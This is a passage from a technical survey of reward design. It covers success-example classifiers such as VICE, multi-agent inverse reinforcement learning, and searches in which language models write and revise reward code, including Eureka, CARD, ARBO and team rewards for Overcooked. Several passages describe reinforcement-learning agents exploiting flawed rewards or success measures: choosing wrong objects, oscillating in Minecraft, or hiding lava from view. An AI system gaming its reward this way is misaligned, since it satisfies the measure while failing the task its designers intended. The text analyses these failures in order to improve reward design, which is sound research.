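Ant and Pusher each needed 1,000 rounds of 10,000 steps, or 10 million steps each, which is too many for a physical robot. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), some of whom had also worked on VICE, adapted the method to learn on a real robotic arm within hours. They also wanted to reduce the number of success examples needed, which they put at around 50,000 for tasks with images, although the original VICE experiments had used 1,000 and 10,000.

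They made three changes to the loop. The robot now learns from a store of all its past experience, which also supplies the negative examples. The success examples no longer include actions, because a photograph of a mug on a coaster doesn't show what the robot should do next. The program fills in actions from the current policy instead. Finally, at regular intervals, the program looks at the states reached since its last question, picks the one with the highest estimated probability of success, and asks a person whether it is a success.

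Singh and colleagues found that a common way of choosing which cases to label, asking about those the classifier is least certain of, worked poorly here. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate everywhere, as long as it doesn't give high scores to failures, so the states to ask about are the ones with high scores. If the person says yes, the state joins the success examples. This helps when the examples are narrow, because it could add a delivery at the right-hand window. If the person says no, nothing needs to change, since VICE already treats the state as a negative.

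They also smoothed the classifier with *mixup*, which trains it on blends of two inputs. For example, a blend of 70% success image and 30% failure image gets the label 0.7. This discourages sudden jumps in the score, which would make the reward sparse again.

For each real task, the robot started with 80 success images. The table gives the success rate of the trained policies over ten trials.

| Task | Questions | Training time | VICE with questions | Questions without VICE | VICE alone | Fixed classifier |
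|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 1.5 hours | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Put a book in an empty slot | 75 | 3 hours | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

In the method without VICE, the classifier learned only from the examples and the person's answers. Only the combination of VICE with the person's answers succeeded at all three tasks, so the questions and the automatic negatives seem to correct different errors. The bookshelf had more than one free slot, and the success images showed books in different slots. The robot learned to use whichever was closer, which it couldn't have learned from a single image of the goal.

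The simulated experiments, with five training runs per method and only ten success images, show more about how reliably training works than ten trials of a trained policy do. Without questions, VICE solved simulated pushing in every run but failed completely with the real mug, despite having eight times as many examples. On a simulated door, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others, while VICE with questions reached nearly 100% success. Success examples alone can be enough, but it is hard to predict for which tasks.

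### What success examples leave undetermined

Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, point out that success examples cannot determine the probability of success, even with unlimited data. If $p_U(s)$ is how often the person who collected the examples was in state $s$, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(e = 1 \mid s) = \frac{p_U(s \mid e = 1)}{p_U(s)}\; p_U(e = 1).$$

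The examples reveal only $p_U(s \mid e = 1)$. Suppose a person has 100 photographs of successful deliveries, 90 at the left window and 10 at the right. If they tried the left window 900 times and the right window 10 times, the left works 10% of the time and the right always works. The photographs would be the same if they had tried the left 90 times and the right 100 times, but then the left would always work and the right would work 10% of the time.

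Earlier methods, including VICE, deal with this by assuming that the person visited each state as often as it appears in the agent's data. Eysenbach and colleagues give an example where this assumption fails. A person tidying up tends to use shelves at eye level, while a robot mostly deals with shelves near the floor. The robot would conclude that high shelves are more satisfactory, though they may be much harder for it to reach. The alternative is to assume the worst-case $p_U$, which leads to a policy that tries to reach many of the success examples, not just the easiest.

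Their own method, *recursive classification of examples*, does without a separate reward. It trains a classifier $C(s, a)$ to predict whether success will come at some point in the future. The ratio $\rho = C/(1 - C)$ should satisfy

$$\rho(s, a) = (1 - \gamma)\, p(e = 1 \mid s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\rho(s', a')\big],$$

so the chance of future success depends on success now and on the same ratio one step later. In training, success examples get the label 1. Any other state gets a label based on the classifier's own ratio $w$ for the next step, $\gamma w / (1 + \gamma w)$. For $w = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the label is 0.33. A state shortly before success therefore doesn't count as a complete failure.

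With 200 success examples per task, this method did better than VICE and several other methods on all seven simulated manipulation tasks. On some, such as hammering in a nail and picking an object out of a bin, none of the others made any progress. Eysenbach and colleagues checked that the other methods could solve a simple reaching task, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the gap. However, asking a person questions had been decisive for VICE on the real robot, and no method in this comparison could do that. The classifier's probabilities were also poorly calibrated, and all the methods struggled with image-based versions of the harder tasks.

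### Later success classifiers

Some recent robotics research has returned to a fixed classifier, but with more carefully chosen failures. For *PAKT* (2026), a person recorded about 1,500 successful and 3,000 unsuccessful images per task by remote control before training began. The failures deliberately included near misses, such as a memory module pushed halfway in or touching the wrong slot. The classifier then stayed frozen. These near misses are the visual counterpart of guard conditions on an event list and have the same weakness, in that the designer has to anticipate errors that VICE would collect automatically.

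*CriticHack* (2026) shows that a visual reward can favour failures that look like success. It examines a training recipe in which a visual model ends the robot's attempt when the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. The model accepted 73.4% of real successes and only 1.6% of ordinary failures, but it accepted 89.4% of attempts in which the robot completed the task with the wrong object. An agent trained on this reward would score higher by choosing the wrong object. The researchers could see this risk before training, because in 512 attempts by the untrained policy, those with the wrong object scored 0.70 on average, compared with 0.63 for all attempts. In a kitchen with two recipes, a model that recognises a served soup but confuses onion with tomato would create the same problem.

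*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) estimates the chance of eventual success, as Eysenbach and colleagues do. It contrasts this with progress rewards, which estimate how far a task has advanced. Its reward changes most at the moments that decide whether the attempt will succeed, and it can fall after a mistake and rise again after a recovery.

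The agent's own successes can also serve as examples. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) keeps the sparse reward for the outcome and adds a learned reward for staying close to past successes and away from past failures. The added reward made learning much faster, and the paper proves that it doesn't change which policy is best. The proof assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, so it wouldn't cover a cook whose partner is unpredictable. The method also helped on real robots, though, where that assumption fails.

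### A picture of joint success

In a team, the event depends on what everyone does, so its probability becomes $p(e = 1 \mid s, a^A, a^B)$. A photograph of a served soup shows that the pair succeeded but not who fetched the onions, so credit assignment is as difficult as with an ordinary team reward.

The photograph also doesn't show how the cooks treated each other before the delivery. The obstructive cook who waits in the corridor and the considerate cook who waits beside it can end up in identical pictures of a delivery. A designer could instead collect pictures of a clear corridor and use the ALL query, which in principle would let a reward distinguish the two cooks. But a single image rarely shows where the partner wants to go, so the examples would probably have to be short sequences.

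Examples can also specify too much. Suppose the cook in the green hat is at the serving window in every success photograph. The classifier may learn that the green hat is part of success. If the other cook then makes a delivery, the retraining loop adds that delivery to the negative examples, and its score falls. The pair would learn a fixed division of roles that the designer didn't intend, and an agent trained this way is likely to do badly with an unfamiliar partner. A hand-written reward of 20 points for a soup avoids this problem because it is the same whoever serves. Singh and colleagues' questions might also help, since a person would say yes to a soup from either cook.

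Nobody appears to have published a version of VICE for teams, so these are arguments, not experimental results. In the closest work, *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025) give a team a single goal to reach, such as a state in which all opponents are defeated, and no shaping reward. Eysenbach and colleagues had noted that learning from a single success example is the same problem as learning to reach a goal.

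Each agent learns a score for its own observation $o$ and action $a$,

$$f(o, a, g) = -\lVert \phi(o, a) - \psi(g) \rVert,$$

where two networks, $\phi$ and $\psi$, turn the agent's situation and the team's goal $g$ into points in the same space. Training moves the points together if the team later reached $g$ and apart if $g$ is a random other outcome. The agents can therefore learn from any outcome they happen to reach, even if they have never reached the one that counts. In five test environments, Nimonkar and colleagues compared their method with others that had the same sparse signal. It was the only one to earn any reward in four of them, and it nearly tripled the success rate in the fifth. The four include battles from the computer game StarCraft II.

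This is good evidence that a team can learn from a description of the outcome alone. The designer still has to choose which features of the observations make up the goal, though Nimonkar and colleagues report that the method isn't very sensitive to this choice. The method also doesn't directly measure who contributed. When a soup is served, it counts the actions of a cook who only paced about as having led to the soup, and only comparison over many episodes can show that those actions made little difference. The agents share a policy network and train together, so the results don't show how well they would work with an agent they hadn't trained with.

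### Learning from demonstrations by a whole team

Full demonstrations contain what a picture of the result leaves out. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the algorithm underlying VICE to several agents, using recordings of an expert team. Each agent $i$ has its own discriminator,

$$D_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{e^{f_i} + \pi_i(a_i \mid s)}, \qquad f_i = g_i(s, a_i) + \gamma h_i(s') - h_i(s).$$

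The form is the same as in VICE, with $e^{f_i}$ in place of the event probability. The last two terms of $f_i$ are potential-based shaping, with $h_i$ as the potential. Many rewards that differ only by such shaping explain the same demonstrations equally well, so the program learns the shaping separately to get a cleaner estimate of the actual reward $g_i$.

The theory also needs a definition of good play that allows for mistakes. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent chooses a worse action, but real experts sometimes do. Yu, Song and Ermon therefore assume that the agents take turns adjusting their actions while the others stay fixed, and that each picks an action with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda Q}$, where $Q$ is its expected return. The choice is uniformly random at $\lambda = 0$ and approaches the best reply to the others as $\lambda$ grows. With $\lambda = 1$ and two actions worth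 2 and 1, an agent picks the better one about 73% of the time.

The experiments covered two cooperative tasks, each with 200 recorded episodes of 50 steps. In one, three agents must reach three landmarks, and in the other, a speaker guides a listener to the right landmark. The comparison method, MA-GAIL, imitates the experts without recovering a reward. The table gives the average return, and values closer to zero are better.

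| Policy | Three landmarks | Speaker and listener |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | −43.2 | −12.7 |
| Learned reward for each agent | −47.5 | −12.7 |
| Imitation only (MA-GAIL) | −52.8 | −12.8 |
| Random | −391.3 | −125.8 |

Both methods came close to the experts. The learned rewards were somewhat better with three landmarks, and in the other task the difference was far smaller than the variation between runs. The reward functions of different agents were also highly correlated, even though the program had no information that the agents were cooperating. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to learn what a team values by watching it. But the experts were programs that Yu, Song and Ermon had trained on the true reward, and the learners started by copying them. The results therefore don't show how well the method would work with recordings of people, who are less consistent.

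Demonstrations can show that one cook steps aside for the other, and separate discriminators can give each cook a reward for its own part. But to collect demonstrations, the designer needs a team that already cooperates well, whereas VICE needs only pictures of what such a team would achieve. The demonstrations also contain that team's conventions, such as always walking clockwise, and the learned reward may favour them even when a new partner walks the other way.

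One could build a team version of VICE by training these separate discriminators on success examples. However, if they all learned from the same pictures of joint success, they would have little basis for rewarding the agents differently. The amount of computing needed would be another obstacle. In *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic*, Jeon, Barde and colleagues (2020) criticise the method of Yu, Song and Ermon for needing a great deal of experience and for having been tested only with small teams. Their own version still learns from expert demonstrations, but it reuses past experience, as Singh and colleagues did for VICE, and needs far fewer steps, especially as the number of agents grows.

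## How a language model writes and revises reward code

A language model can write a reward as ordinary code, which people can read and correct part by part, unlike the neural network weights that store a learned success classifier's reward. This *reward program* takes the state and the agent's action and returns a number. It can use any condition, distance or formula that the programming language allows.

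Researchers developed this approach on tasks with one agent, mostly simulated robots. They give the model a description of the task, together with the environment's code or a list of the variables it may use. The model writes one or more reward programs, and a standard learning algorithm trains an agent on each. A separate *success measure*, usually written by a person, scores the trained agents. The scores and other training statistics go back to the model, which revises its code. This loop is a *reward search*, and it looks for

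$$R_{\text{best}} = \arg\max_{R} F\big(A(R)\big).$$

Here $A(R)$ is the policy that the learning algorithm produces from the reward program $R$, and $F$ is the success measure, which in Overcooked would be the task return. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) defines the problem this way and explains why it takes a lot of computation. No formula gives $F(A(R))$, so the only way to evaluate a reward program is to train an agent on it.

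### Eureka

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, ran this loop with GPT-4 on 29 simulated robot tasks. One search works as follows:

1. A script extracts the part of the environment's code that defines what the agent observes. The model receives this code, a short task description and general advice on format, but no example of a reward for the task.
2. The model writes 16 reward programs independently. Each must return the value of every component of the reward as well as the total.
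3. The learning algorithm trains one agent on each program, and the success measure scores the agents.
4. The program with the highest score goes back to the model with a *reward reflection*, a text that lists the value of each component and the success measure at regular points during training.
5. The model writes 16 revised programs, and the search continues in this way for five rounds.

For each task, Ma and colleagues ran five searches, a total of $16 \times 5 \times 5 = 400$ training runs, and used the best result. Each search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors.

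Asking for 16 programs at a time protects the search against code that doesn't run. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that 17% of Eureka's programs failed to run when tested on other tasks. If failures were independent, the chance of all 16 programs failing would be $0.17^{16}$, less than one in a trillion.

Code that runs can still define a bad reward, and the reflection is meant to help the language model fix this. The instructions tell the model to rewrite the whole reward function if success stays near zero. If a component hardly changes during training, the model should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If one component is far larger than the rest, the model should scale it down to a similar size.

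In one search, a simulated humanoid had to run as fast as possible. The reward was $e^{v} + e^{h}$, where $v$ is the forward speed and $h$ the height of the torso. The reflection listed a speed component that grew from about 1 to 204 and a height component that stayed near 3.3. The model changed the reward to $e^{v/5} + e^{h/10}$ and added a penalty for energetic movements. At a speed of 5.3 and a height of 1.2, the rescaling reduces the ratio of the speed component to the height component from about 60 to about 2.6. The score rose from 3.79 to 4.37, but each score comes from a single training run, so part of the gain may be luck.

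Two further tests give better evidence that revision helps. When Ma and colleagues reduced the reflection to the success measure alone, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%. Two rounds of 16 programs also gave better results than 32 first attempts, so the benefit doesn't come only from trying more programs.

### A reward for opening a drawer

In one of the 29 tasks, a robot arm has to open a cabinet. The task description is only "To open the cabinet door", and the attempt succeeds if the drawer moves by more than 0.39. One of Eureka's reward programs amounts to this:

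```
reach   = 1 / (1 + 20 * distance(gripper, handle))
grasp   = exp(-20 * (distance(left finger, handle)
                     + distance(right finger, handle)))
opening = exp(20 * how far the drawer is open)
reward  = reach + grasp + opening
```

Only `opening` follows directly from the task description. The model added the other two components without being asked, using variables in the code. They measure the distance between the gripper and the handle, and the distance of each finger from the handle.

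All three terms change gradually rather than marking events, so the robot gets a signal long before the drawer moves. Their relative sizes also encourage it to pull. `reach` and `grasp` can't exceed 1 each, while `opening` is 1 for a closed drawer, 7.4 at 0.1 and about 2,440 at 0.39. A robot that holds the handle without pulling earns at most 3 points per step, far less than it could earn by opening the drawer.

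This program scored 11.98 on a scale where the success measure alone scores 0 and the expert-written reward scores 1. During training, its values tended to fall when those of the expert's reward rose (the correlation was −0.30), so the model had not simply reproduced the expert's solution.

### How strong was the human baseline?

Nine of the tasks come with the simulator Isaac Gym, and 20 come from Dexterity, a benchmark in which two robot hands catch objects, open bottles or stack blocks. A single policy controls both hands, so neither hand has to adapt to an unfamiliar partner.

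Ma and colleagues report that Eureka beat the expert-written rewards on 24 of 29 tasks (83%). This count seems to include ties, because in their detailed results they describe Eureka as *equal to or better than* the experts on all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks. The average improvement was 52%, after they limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 so that a few extreme results would not dominate. This average is still a poor guide to a typical task, because seven or eight tasks at the upper limit would be enough to produce it if Eureka only matched the experts on all the others.

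The comparison favoured the experts in some ways. The researchers who designed the tasks had also written the expert rewards, and the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned to make those rewards work well. But Eureka could try 400 programs per task, more than most human designers could manage, and some of the expert rewards were poor.

The expert reward for Kettle, in which the hands have to pour water from a kettle into a bucket, led to a success rate of only 0.11. The way the code rewards bringing the spout to the bucket may explain this. The reward penalises the distances between the fingertips and the two handles, and it adds a bonus of $0.5 - 2d$, where $d$ is the distance from the spout to the bucket, once the five fingertip distances of each hand add up to less than 0.7. In training, this sum averaged 0.88 for the left hand, so the bonus rarely applied. The bonus is also negative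 if $d$ is above 0.25, so moving the hands into position could lower the reward. Starting from this code, Eureka reached a success rate of 0.91 after one round of revision.

Ma and colleagues suggest that designers generally know which variables matter but are less skilled at combining them into a reward. The Kettle example fits this, since the expert chose sensible distances but combined them badly. "Human-level" in their paper's title therefore means the level of the rewards that came with two benchmarks, not the best a person could achieve with the same number of training runs.

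A good reward sometimes had to be combined with training in stages. Ma and colleagues used Eureka to teach a simulated hand to spin a pen. The hand first learned to turn the pen to random positions, then trained with the same reward on a fixed sequence of positions, and eventually spun the pen many times in a row. A hand trained on the sequence from the start with the same reward never completed a spin.

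### Feedback about behaviour

Component statistics can show that part of a reward isn't working, but they don't describe what the agent did, which a person watching it can do. *Text2Reward* (2023) presents a system that writes reward code from a compact description of the environment and revises the code in response to human comments. On 13 of 17 robot manipulation tasks, its programs led to success rates and learning speeds similar to or better than those from expert-written rewards. Human feedback improved the results further.

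Human comments take time, so *Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to examine behaviour instead. Its agents search for diamonds in the computer game *Minecraft*, where diamonds are rare and lava is a frequent cause of death. After each round of training, the model reads the last moments of failed attempts and suggests changes to the reward. It also reviews each new reward program, up to three times, before training begins.

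The researchers fixed the size of the rewards in advance. The model decides only whether an outcome is good or bad, for 1 or −1 point, and whether an intermediate step is good or bad, for 0.1 or −0.1. This keeps individual rewards in proportion, but it doesn't prevent loops, because eleven good steps still earn more than one good outcome. The agents duly found loopholes:

- The original reward encouraged movement, so the agent stepped back and forth between two positions. The model changed the code to reward places that the agent had not visited before.
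- Agents kept dying in lava, so the model added a penalty for having lava in view.
- The agent then looked at the ceiling or the floor to keep the lava out of sight, and stopped exploring properly. The model restricted how far it could look up or down.

After the third change, the agent learned to turn left or right when it saw lava and went on searching. These changes are guard conditions like those on a human designer's event list, and like a human designer, the model added them only after an agent had exploited their absence. The model needed the record of behaviour because the movement component alone would have made the stepping back and forth look like progress. With the final system, the agents completed the whole process of obtaining a diamond in 36.5% of attempts.

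Sun and colleagues wanted to avoid both human comments and extra queries to a language model. In their method, CARD, an ordinary program turns the training statistics and a few trajectories into text for the model. From the second round on, it also tests each revised reward on old trajectories before anyone trains an agent on it. Ideally, the reward should satisfy

$$\min_{\tau \in \mathcal{S}} \bar r(\tau) > \max_{\tau \in \mathcal{F}} \bar r(\tau),$$

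where $\mathcal{S}$ contains the successful trajectories, $\mathcal{F}$ the failed ones, and $\bar r(\tau)$ is the discounted reward divided by the number of steps. In practice, it is enough if the reward ranks successes above failures often enough. If it doesn't, the model gets an explanation and CARD skips the training run.

The test uses averages because successful attempts often end early, so a failed attempt can collect a higher total by lasting longer. But the agent maximises the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a success takes 50 steps and earns 2 points per step, and a failure takes 200 steps and earns 1 point per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted totals are 79 for the success and 87 for the failure. Dividing each total by its number of steps gives averages of 1.58 and 0.43, so the reward passes the test. An agent trained on this reward would still earn more by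 failing slowly, like the cook who earns points for holding a soup and never delivers it. The test can reject some bad rewards with little computation, but a reward that passes can still favour failure.

On 10 of 12 manipulation tasks, CARD's rewards did about as well as expert-written ones or better, and they were clearly better on three. CARD used about 14,000 *tokens* (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) per task, compared with 663,000 for Eureka. Most of the difference arises because CARD writes one program per round instead of 16 and stops after two revisions. It therefore also trains agents on at most three programs per task, whereas one Eureka search trains them on 80.

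A third revision helped on two difficult tasks, Door Unlock and Sweep Into, but considerably lowered success on two others. In Door Unlock, the first revision made no difference, but success rose when the second added a 10-point bonus for completing the task.

Sun and colleagues also measured how often the code failed to run. The failure rate was 48% for Text2Reward without human feedback, 17% for Eureka and 12% for CARD. It was lowest, at 6%, for an older method in which the model only combines reward functions written by people. That method gives the model fewer chances to make mistakes, but people must decide beforehand what a reward can contain.

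### Organising the search

Eureka builds each round on the best program from the previous round and discards everything else. If revising that program doesn't lead to better ones, the search may get stuck. Later methods therefore keep more information from earlier rounds and select more carefully what to revise.

R\*, a method from 2025, keeps a population of programs. As Li, Tan and Wang describe it, the model either revises the best program so far or combines parts of two good ones, and a separate stage adjusts the numbers in the code. *RF-Agent* (2026) presents a method that arranges programs in a tree, where each branch is a revision. The method uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which tends to extend branches that have done well but also extends some it has explored less.

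Li, Tan and Wang argue that these methods still waste most of the information they produce. In searches of this kind on seven tasks, 77% of 684 programs neither improved on the best result nor appeared in a later prompt, though each had required a full training run. In their own method, *agentic reward black-box optimization* (ARBO), the model works as an agent with access to a file system, so it can look up the code, score, component curves and error messages of every earlier program. It keeps notes on what may have gone wrong, then writes the next programs.

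The model can't start an evaluation or change the recorded results, and a fixed schedule determines when it refines the best program and when it starts afresh. The schedule matters on hard tasks. In a simulated power grid, an ordinary coding agent with the same model and number of training runs achieved much less.

Li, Tan and Wang compared the methods on ten Dexterity tasks, with the same language model and 128 programs per task.

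| Method | Earlier programs the model sees | Average success rate | Tokens per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARBO | Any that it looks up | 0.918 | 199,000 |
| Eureka | The best of the previous batch | 0.792 | 7,400 |
| RF-Agent | Up to four from the tree | 0.707 | 20,800 |
| R\* | The best so far, or two good ones | 0.640 | 9,500 |

All the methods found far better rewards than the success measure itself, which gave an average of 0.014 when used as the reward. ARBO's average after 64 programs was higher than any other method's after 128.

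More surprisingly, Eureka, the oldest and simplest method in the table, beat both structured searches. This may be due as much to how the comparison was run as to the methods themselves. Li, Tan and Wang had to rebuild R\* from its description because its code wasn't available, and their version scored 0 on one task. Without that task, its average is 0.711. Each program was also trained with only one random seed during the search, and the results for individual tasks vary widely. For example, Eureka scored 0.972 and RF-Agent 0.484 in Door Close Outward, but RF-Agent scored 0.819 and Eureka 0.676 in Catch Underarm.

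ARBO had the largest advantage on the task where success was rarest. In power grid control, where most of the other methods never kept the system running for the full four weeks, it had by far the highest score. In traffic control, where each step gives useful feedback, it did no better than the others. ARBO also needs a capable language model, and its search achieved almost nothing with one that doesn't reason before answering.

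Training takes most of the time, so the higher token count matters less than it seems. On these ten tasks, a training run took 23 to 134 minutes, with an average of about an hour, so testing 128 programs one after another would take about 128 hours. *RF-Agent* also lists the repeated training runs as a limitation. In *R^2E* (2026), the model has separate roles for exploring new rewards and cautiously refining old ones, and a shared pool keeps the best programs. The paper leaves open how to learn from failed rewards and when to stop a search. For teams of agents, Urgun goes further than ARBO by letting the model inspect the agents' behaviour and start its own trial training runs.

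### What the designer still has to provide

All these searches need a simulator fast enough for many training runs. Ma and colleagues used Isaac Gym, which can speed up training by up to a thousand times. A search in Overcooked that trained agents on 80 programs for 100 million steps each, the length of Yu and colleagues' final training, would need 8 billion steps. That is about 15 times as many as Hidden-Utility Self-Play needs for one kitchen. Shorter training runs would reduce this total, but they could favour rewards that help early in training and fail later.

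The designer also has to provide usable code. Eureka's instructions forbid the model to introduce new input variables, so a reward can't depend on anything that the environment doesn't expose. For *Minecraft*, Li, Yang and colleagues first had to define an interface that gives the model the distance to the nearest block of each visible type, the agent's health and past positions, and changes in its inventory.

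The success measure is the hardest part, because it determines which reward programs the search keeps. Eureka's measure for the Kettle task counts a success when the spout is within 0.05 of the bucket, without checking whether any water comes out. A reward program that teaches the hands to hold a full kettle beside the bucket would get a perfect score. The measure can also take priority over the task description. Door Open Inward is described, apparently by mistake, as a task of closing an open door, but the search keeps whichever reward program gets the door open.

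Sometimes the measure of success is hard to write. The humanoid task used forward speed, and Eureka found a reward that made the robot run fast but not naturally. Ma and colleagues then replaced the automatic reflection with a person's comments in everyday language. The robot trained this way ran slightly slower, but most of the 20 people who compared videos of the two results preferred it.

In Overcooked, a language model with access to both cooks' positions could write a penalty for standing in a partner's way. But if the success measure is the task return, and a cook who blocks its partner delivers as many soups as one who doesn't, the search won't favor reward code that includes the penalty. A designer who wants to discourage blocking still has to find a way to measure it.

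## Language-model rewards for teams of agents

Most of the reward programs described so far return a single number, even in the tasks with two robot hands, because one policy controls both hands. A team of separate learners needs a number for each agent. If $r_t$ is the shared task reward, agent $i$ trains on

$$\tilde r_{t,i} = r_t + \lambda\, r_{t,i}^{(p)},$$

where $r_{t,i}^{(p)}$ is the shaping reward that program $p$ gives this agent at step $t$, and $\lambda$ is a fixed scale. Urgun and Gungor used this form in their study of March 2026. The language model now decides who gets the points as well as what earns them, and this allows a mistake that can't occur with one agent.

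As with hand-written events, giving the points for an onion only to the cook who adds it can make the two cooks compete for the last open slot in the pot. Giving both cooks the points stops this competition, but a cook who paces in a corner then earns as much as the one who works.

Urgun and Gungor use the term *incentive drift* for generated rewards that make agents compete this way. Component statistics like Eureka's would not show it, because the onion component has the same total whichever cook earns it.

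### A search with three measures of teamwork

Urgun and Gungor run a small search for a reward function for each Overcooked kitchen. The language model writes four reward programs, receives their performance results, and writes four more. Before training, an automatic check limits the size of the rewards and rejects any program that returns the wrong kind of output, gives different outputs for the same input, or fails when a variable is missing. If a program crashes, the model gets the error message and a few attempts to repair the code.

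MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, trains a new pair of cooks for 21 rounds with each program that passes. During training, MAPPO estimates future reward from the state of the whole kitchen, but each cook chooses its actions from its own observation.

The task return alone decides which program wins. For the next generation, the model also receives three measurements of how the program treats the cooks and how they play. Let $S_i$ be the discounted sum of the shaping reward that cook $i$ receives in an episode. For two cooks, and without a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the measures are

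$$\Delta = \frac{|S_1 - S_2|}{|S_1| + |S_2|}, \qquad \rho = \mathrm{corr}\big(r_{:,1}^{(p)},\, r_{:,2}^{(p)}\big), \qquad \mathrm{NMI} = \frac{I(A_1; A_2)}{\sqrt{H(A_1)\,H(A_2)}}.$$

- *Payoff imbalance*, $\Delta$, is 0 if both cooks earn the same shaping reward and 1 if one of them earns all of it. Totals of 30 and 10 give 0.5.
- *Incentive alignment*, $\rho$, is the correlation between the two cooks' shaping rewards from step to step.
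- *Action coupling*, NMI, is the normalised mutual information. It measures how much one cook's action reveals about the other's, relative to how varied their actions are. It is 0 if they act independently and 1 if each action determines the other.

For larger teams, Urgun and Gungor average alignment and coupling over all pairs of agents.

These numbers can be misleading. A program that gives both cooks the same reward at every step has no imbalance and perfect alignment, even if one cook does nothing. It also discards information that would help with credit assignment. Conversely, if one cook earns a point every ten steps for leaving an onion on the counter, and its partner earns a point five steps later each time for picking it up, they are working together well, but the correlation between their rewards is −0.11. Coupling can also be high in a deadlock. If two cooks meet in a corridor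 and keep stepping left and right together, each one's action perfectly predicts the other's, but they deliver no soup.

The measures don't affect selection, so they can lead to a poor revision but can't cause it to be selected. Urgun and Gungor report that coupling rose over the generations in all four kitchens, and alignment in three. In Forced Coordination, where the cooks work in turns, they report that imbalance fell instead. These results are averages over only the programs that reached a minimum task return. The study didn't include a search without the three measures, so it doesn't show whether they helped.

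### Returns in four kitchens

The table gives the task return with the task reward alone and with the selected program from each generation.

| Kitchen | Task reward only | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 322 | 381 |

The gains are large, especially where the cooks depend on each other most. However, the baseline agents received only the task reward, without the hand-written rewards for three events that designers normally add. The table therefore shows that a language model can write a useful shaping reward for a team, but not that this reward is better than the hand-written ones.

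The published spread, such as 103 ± 29 in Forced Coordination, measures variation between evaluation episodes, not between training runs with the same program. The selection also favours the generated rewards, because the table compares the best of four programs with what appears to be a single baseline run. The highest-scoring of four equally good programs would, by luck, average about one standard deviation above their mean. If training runs had a standard deviation of 30 points (an invented figure), luck could explain nearly all of the first generation's 32-point gain in Cramped Room, but not the 89-point gain in Coordination Ring.

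In Coordination Ring, the baseline's published figure of 0.15 deliveries per episode is probably a misprint for 0.65. Each delivery earns 20 points, so 0.15 deliveries would give a return of 3, but the published return is 13, which matches 0.65 deliveries. Urgun and Gungor also describe the increase to 7.65 deliveries as nearly twelvefold, which fits 0.65. In the other eleven cases, the return is exactly 20 times the number of deliveries.

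The stated episode length of 200 steps is harder to reconcile with the results. Cramped Room has one pot, and the best cooks delivered 9.4 soups. At the usual 20 steps per soup, the cooking time alone would be 188 steps, which leaves 12 steps for putting in 28 onions and taking out the soup. Either the episodes were longer or the soup cooked faster, so it isn't safe to compare these returns with those of other studies.

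### One program for a family of tasks

This method requires repeating the search for every new kitchen. Urgun tried to avoid that in October 2026 with GARDEN, which develops one reward program for a family of scenarios. After the search, he freezes the program and uses it to train new teams on scenarios hidden from the language model.

The cooking family has three development kitchens (Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and an adapted layout called Bottleneck) and two held-out kitchens (Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit). The second family comes from SMAX, a game modelled on StarCraft battles, in which a team of units fights enemies that follow fixed rules. The development battles have five or eight allied units, and the held-out battles have ten.

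The language model, gpt-6.1-sol, works through a restricted command line. It can read the game's code, recordings of play and the trained policies, and it can write its own programs to analyse them. For each family, it develops six reward programs in three generations of two, and it may do two trial training runs for each. A reward program can keep a small memory during an episode, so its reward can depend on what happened earlier.

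A fixed formula selects the winner:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{3} \sum_{m=1}^{3} \frac{G_m - N_m}{\max(1, |N_m|)}.$$

Here $G_m$ is the task return in the $m$-th of the three development scenarios after training on the generated program, and $N_m$ is the return after training on the native shaping. For kitchens, the formula averages relative gains, so an increase from 40 to 60 counts as much as one from 200 to 300. Kitchens where the native shaping works badly therefore have a strong influence. For battles, the formula averages absolute gains because win rates never exceed 1.

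Each family takes at most 33 training runs: three baseline runs, 18 evaluations and up to 12 trial runs. At about 5 million steps per run, that is at most about 165 million steps, less than a third of what Hidden-Utility Self-Play needs for one kitchen. The resulting program is meant to work in several kitchens.

Urgun trained ten teams per reward on each held-out scenario. For the battles, he also tested programs from two restricted searches. In one, the model received standard training reports but had no command line. In the other, it revised the best earlier program using component statistics, as in Eureka. The table gives averages and standard errors, with kitchen results as percentages of the native result and battle results as percentage win rates.

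| Held-out scenario | Native shaping | Eureka-style feedback | Standard reports | GARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 100 ± 3.4 | not tested | not tested | 158.2 ± 6.8 |
| Counter Circuit | 100 ± 4.3 | not tested | not tested | 152.5 ± 15.8 |
| 10 marines against 11 | 27.3 ± 1.0 | 87.6 ± 0.9 | 91.2 ± 0.7 | 96.1 ± 0.9 |
| 10 random units a side | 74.6 ± 1.8 | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 77.1 ± 0.9 | 83.6 ± 0.9 |

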